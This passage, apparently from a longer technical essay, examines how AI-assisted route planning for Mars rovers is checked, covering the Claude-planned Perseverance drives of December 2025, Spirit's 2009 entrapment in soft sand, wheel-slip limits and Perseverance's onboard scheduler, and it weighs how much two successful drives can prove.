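The team for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, had to produce a new plan every day, and scientists always asked for more observations than the rovers had resources for. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues describe MAPGEN, which helped operators choose among these requests. It combined a plan editor and a model of the rover's resources with an automated planner that enforced safety and timing rules while people worked on the plan. For example, if a picture has to come after a drive and an operator moves the drive to the afternoon, a program of this kind can move the picture later too.

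MAPGEN thus used the same rules for planning and checking, and only people could notice a missing rule. On NASA's other rovers before Perseverance, people did all the planning and checking. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes how science planners wrote schedules by hand and made sure each one met every constraint.

### Two drives in December 2025

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the drives came about. Anthropic develops Claude, which can process images as well as text. JPL's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover.

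Claude worked from pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, and from data on the terrain's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then joined ten-metre segments into a path around the hazards. It also criticised its own waypoints and revised them. This kind of self-checking made plans worse in studies mentioned in the previous section, and Anthropic does not report whether it helped here. Finally, Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

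The engineers ran these commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables of telemetry, the data a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader test that also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The team uses the same simulation every day for plans written by people.

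The two descriptions imply tests of different strength. A program needs no information about the ground to find a command that the flight software would reject, but it needs a terrain map to predict hazards. Neither account gives the source of that map. If it came from the same orbital data that Claude used, a hazard missing from the data would also have been missing from the simulation. The number of variables doesn't rule this out, because a simulated rover on firm ground can produce half a million normal readings even if the real ground is loose.

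After human reviewers made some changes, JPL sent the plans to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Perseverance chose its own path between Claude's waypoints. The rover photographs the terrain with pairs of cameras, builds a height map, and looks for a safe path to the next waypoint. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths the rover considered on 10 December. Seeing them helps rover planners understand why it chose one path over another.

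Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, list how far Perseverance had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025.

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of total distance |
|---|---|---|
| avoid all | finds its own way around obstacles and forbidden zones | 75.3% |
| guarded | follows the given path but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
| unguarded | follows the given path without using its terrain map | 23.4% |

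They also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, but don't explain why this is higher than the figure in the first row.

An overhead picture from NASA shows that the rover stayed very close to Claude's path on 10 December. The picture marks seven waypoints, but a 246-metre path contains about 25 ten-metre segments, so someone or some program must have reduced the number of waypoints. The close match suggests that the rover met little to force it off the route, but it doesn't show whether a human planner would have found a better route.

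### Sand ripples beside a narrow corridor

According to Anthropic, the reviewers found that the plans needed only minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, the rover drivers divided part of the route more precisely than Claude had. That part led through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, and the ripples showed more clearly in photographs from the ground than in images from orbit.

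Claude had not received the ground-level photographs that the reviewers used to make this correction. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, unless JPL meant only the orbital data. Without the photographs, a second language model checking the plan against the same orbital images might have approved the original waypoints.

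The orbital view misses a lot of detail at this scale. A map of the surrounding region that JPL sent to the rover in the same month has a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, so a ripple one metre wide would be only two pixels across.

Each check worked from different information:

| Check | Information | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| digital twin | the commands and a model of the rover, probably with a terrain map | a command that the flight software would reject | hazards that are not in its models |
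| human planners | images from orbit and from the ground, and experience of earlier drives | ripples that are unclear from orbit | loose ground that looks firm |
| the rover's terrain map | pairs of images taken during the drive | a rock or a steep slope ahead | soft ground with a harmless shape |
| the rover's slip measurement | changes between successive images | wheels that turn without moving the rover far enough | loose ground that the wheels haven't reached |

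The third check can't replace the first two, because the rover sees only its immediate surroundings and can't plan far ahead. A path that looks safe from the rover's position may lead into an area with no way through. Another limit, according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), is that a route can look safe based on the shape of the ground and still make the wheels slip.

### A crust over soft sand

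In spring 2009, Spirit was driving beside a low plateau called Home Plate when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. The team later learned that the sand filled a small crater nobody could see in the pictures, and that the rover's left wheels were inside the crater while its right wheels were on firmer ground outside (Lakdawalla, 2009, *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing*).

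The team found the crater by making a height map and subtracting the general slope of the area, which left a shallow depression. The map used pictures taken before Spirit got stuck, so the operators already had some of the evidence but had not analysed it in this way. The map would have shown them only a shallow dip, though, and to predict the accident a simulator would also have needed data on how much weight the crust could carry.

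By then, detecting the problem was not enough to solve it. JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009) reports that the wheels slipped severely during attempts to get out and sank about halfway into the ground. Spirit also had only five working wheels. The team spent months testing ways to free the rover, and in November planned to drive it out along its own tracks. In early 2010, NASA concluded that Spirit would probably never leave the site. Like the parcel robot that entered room B without the parcel, Spirit had reached a dead end before anyone knew that the action was a mistake.

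Perseverance's planners misjudged soft ground too. In autumn 2024, they chose a route up a slope named Summerland Trail, which looked like terrain that rovers had crossed easily before. The ground turned out to be much looser than expected, as Maimone and colleagues report. To measure this, the rover compares successive images and works out how far it has really moved. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover a distance w and the rover has moved a distance d, the slip is

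1 − d / w.

At 50% slip, ten metres of wheel motion move the rover five metres. On Summerland Trail, many drives stopped early because slip exceeded the limit, even after the planners raised it. The planners then noticed rocks showing through the sand on the northern side of the hill and suspected the ground was firmer there. They got the rover across partly by driving it backwards and sideways to the slope, and it eventually reached the top. At another site, slip rose above 94%, and the scientists gave up on their target.

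The slip limits gave the planners a chance to try another route but didn't guarantee a way out, because a wheel has to start slipping before the rover can measure it. The rover measures slip by matching successive images, and on one 75-metre stretch the ground was too featureless for this, which caused 34 failures, or 42% of all such failures in the mission. The planners switched off the standard protection there and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. According to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The firm ground also made the risk easier to accept.

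Whether the December drives tested any of these protections is unclear, since neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how much the wheels slipped.

### How much two drives can prove

With two successes in two attempts, the robustness estimate from the section on VAL gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 29% to 99%. This interval is for the whole process, including the simulation, the human corrections and the rover's own navigation. Claude's unedited plans never ran on Mars, so their success rate is unknown.

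The distances were not unusual for Perseverance. By August 2025 it had driven more than 219 metres on 37 sols, and its record was 411.7 metres. The two AI-planned drives make up about 1% of the 42.3 kilometres it had covered by 11 December. The team's method of producing the waypoints was new, but JPL has published little about it. JPL hasn't reported how many routes Claude proposed, how many the simulator or the reviewers rejected, or what routes human planners would have chosen for the same terrain.

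Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve route-planning time. It doesn't say whether this includes the time spent checking plans, and an estimate from a demonstration is weaker evidence than measured working hours. Both accounts also come from organisations with an interest in the project's success.

Vandi Verma, whom JPL quotes about the AI-planned drives, co-wrote *Roving on the Edge*. It covers rover operations up to 21 December 2025 but doesn't mention those drives. In August, Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes. This may refer to the December drives or to later work. As of October 2026, there seemed to be no technical paper about the drives and no clear report of a third.

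A fair comparison would have Claude and human planners each plan the same drives, then count the changes that reviewers request when they don't know who wrote each plan. Most of these plans would not need to run on Mars.

### The planner that runs on the rover

Perseverance also has an onboard planner with a much longer record. It schedules when the rover drives, takes pictures, heats its motors and sleeps, but it doesn't choose routes or use a language model. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the ground team used to fix these times in advance and add generous margins, so the rover often sat idle after finishing early.

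The onboard planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals. It can't simply move every activity earlier, because motors and instruments must be warm before use, and heating them takes longer and can use more energy in the cold morning. To save computing time, the planner places activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed, so it can miss a schedule that a more thorough search would find.

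Frequent rescheduling made testing harder, because every early or late finish could lead to a different schedule. The test team focused on individual functions and converted hundreds of plans that had already run on Mars into test cases. In mid-2023 the team tried the planner on the rover three times, and regular use began on 5 October.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols and made 10,688 schedules, or about 16 per sol. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the team to return to the old method. The ground team can add optional activities that run only if enough time and energy remain. Over more than 300 sols, 96% of these ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First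 autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity.

These figures show that the planner is useful and has not caused serious trouble, but they don't show how often another part of the rover had to stop an unsafe activity. Before the rover landed, the team planned to use a ground scheduler to predict what the onboard scheduler would do with a given plan. Both use the same core algorithm, which makes the predictions more accurate, but any bug in it would affect both schedulers.
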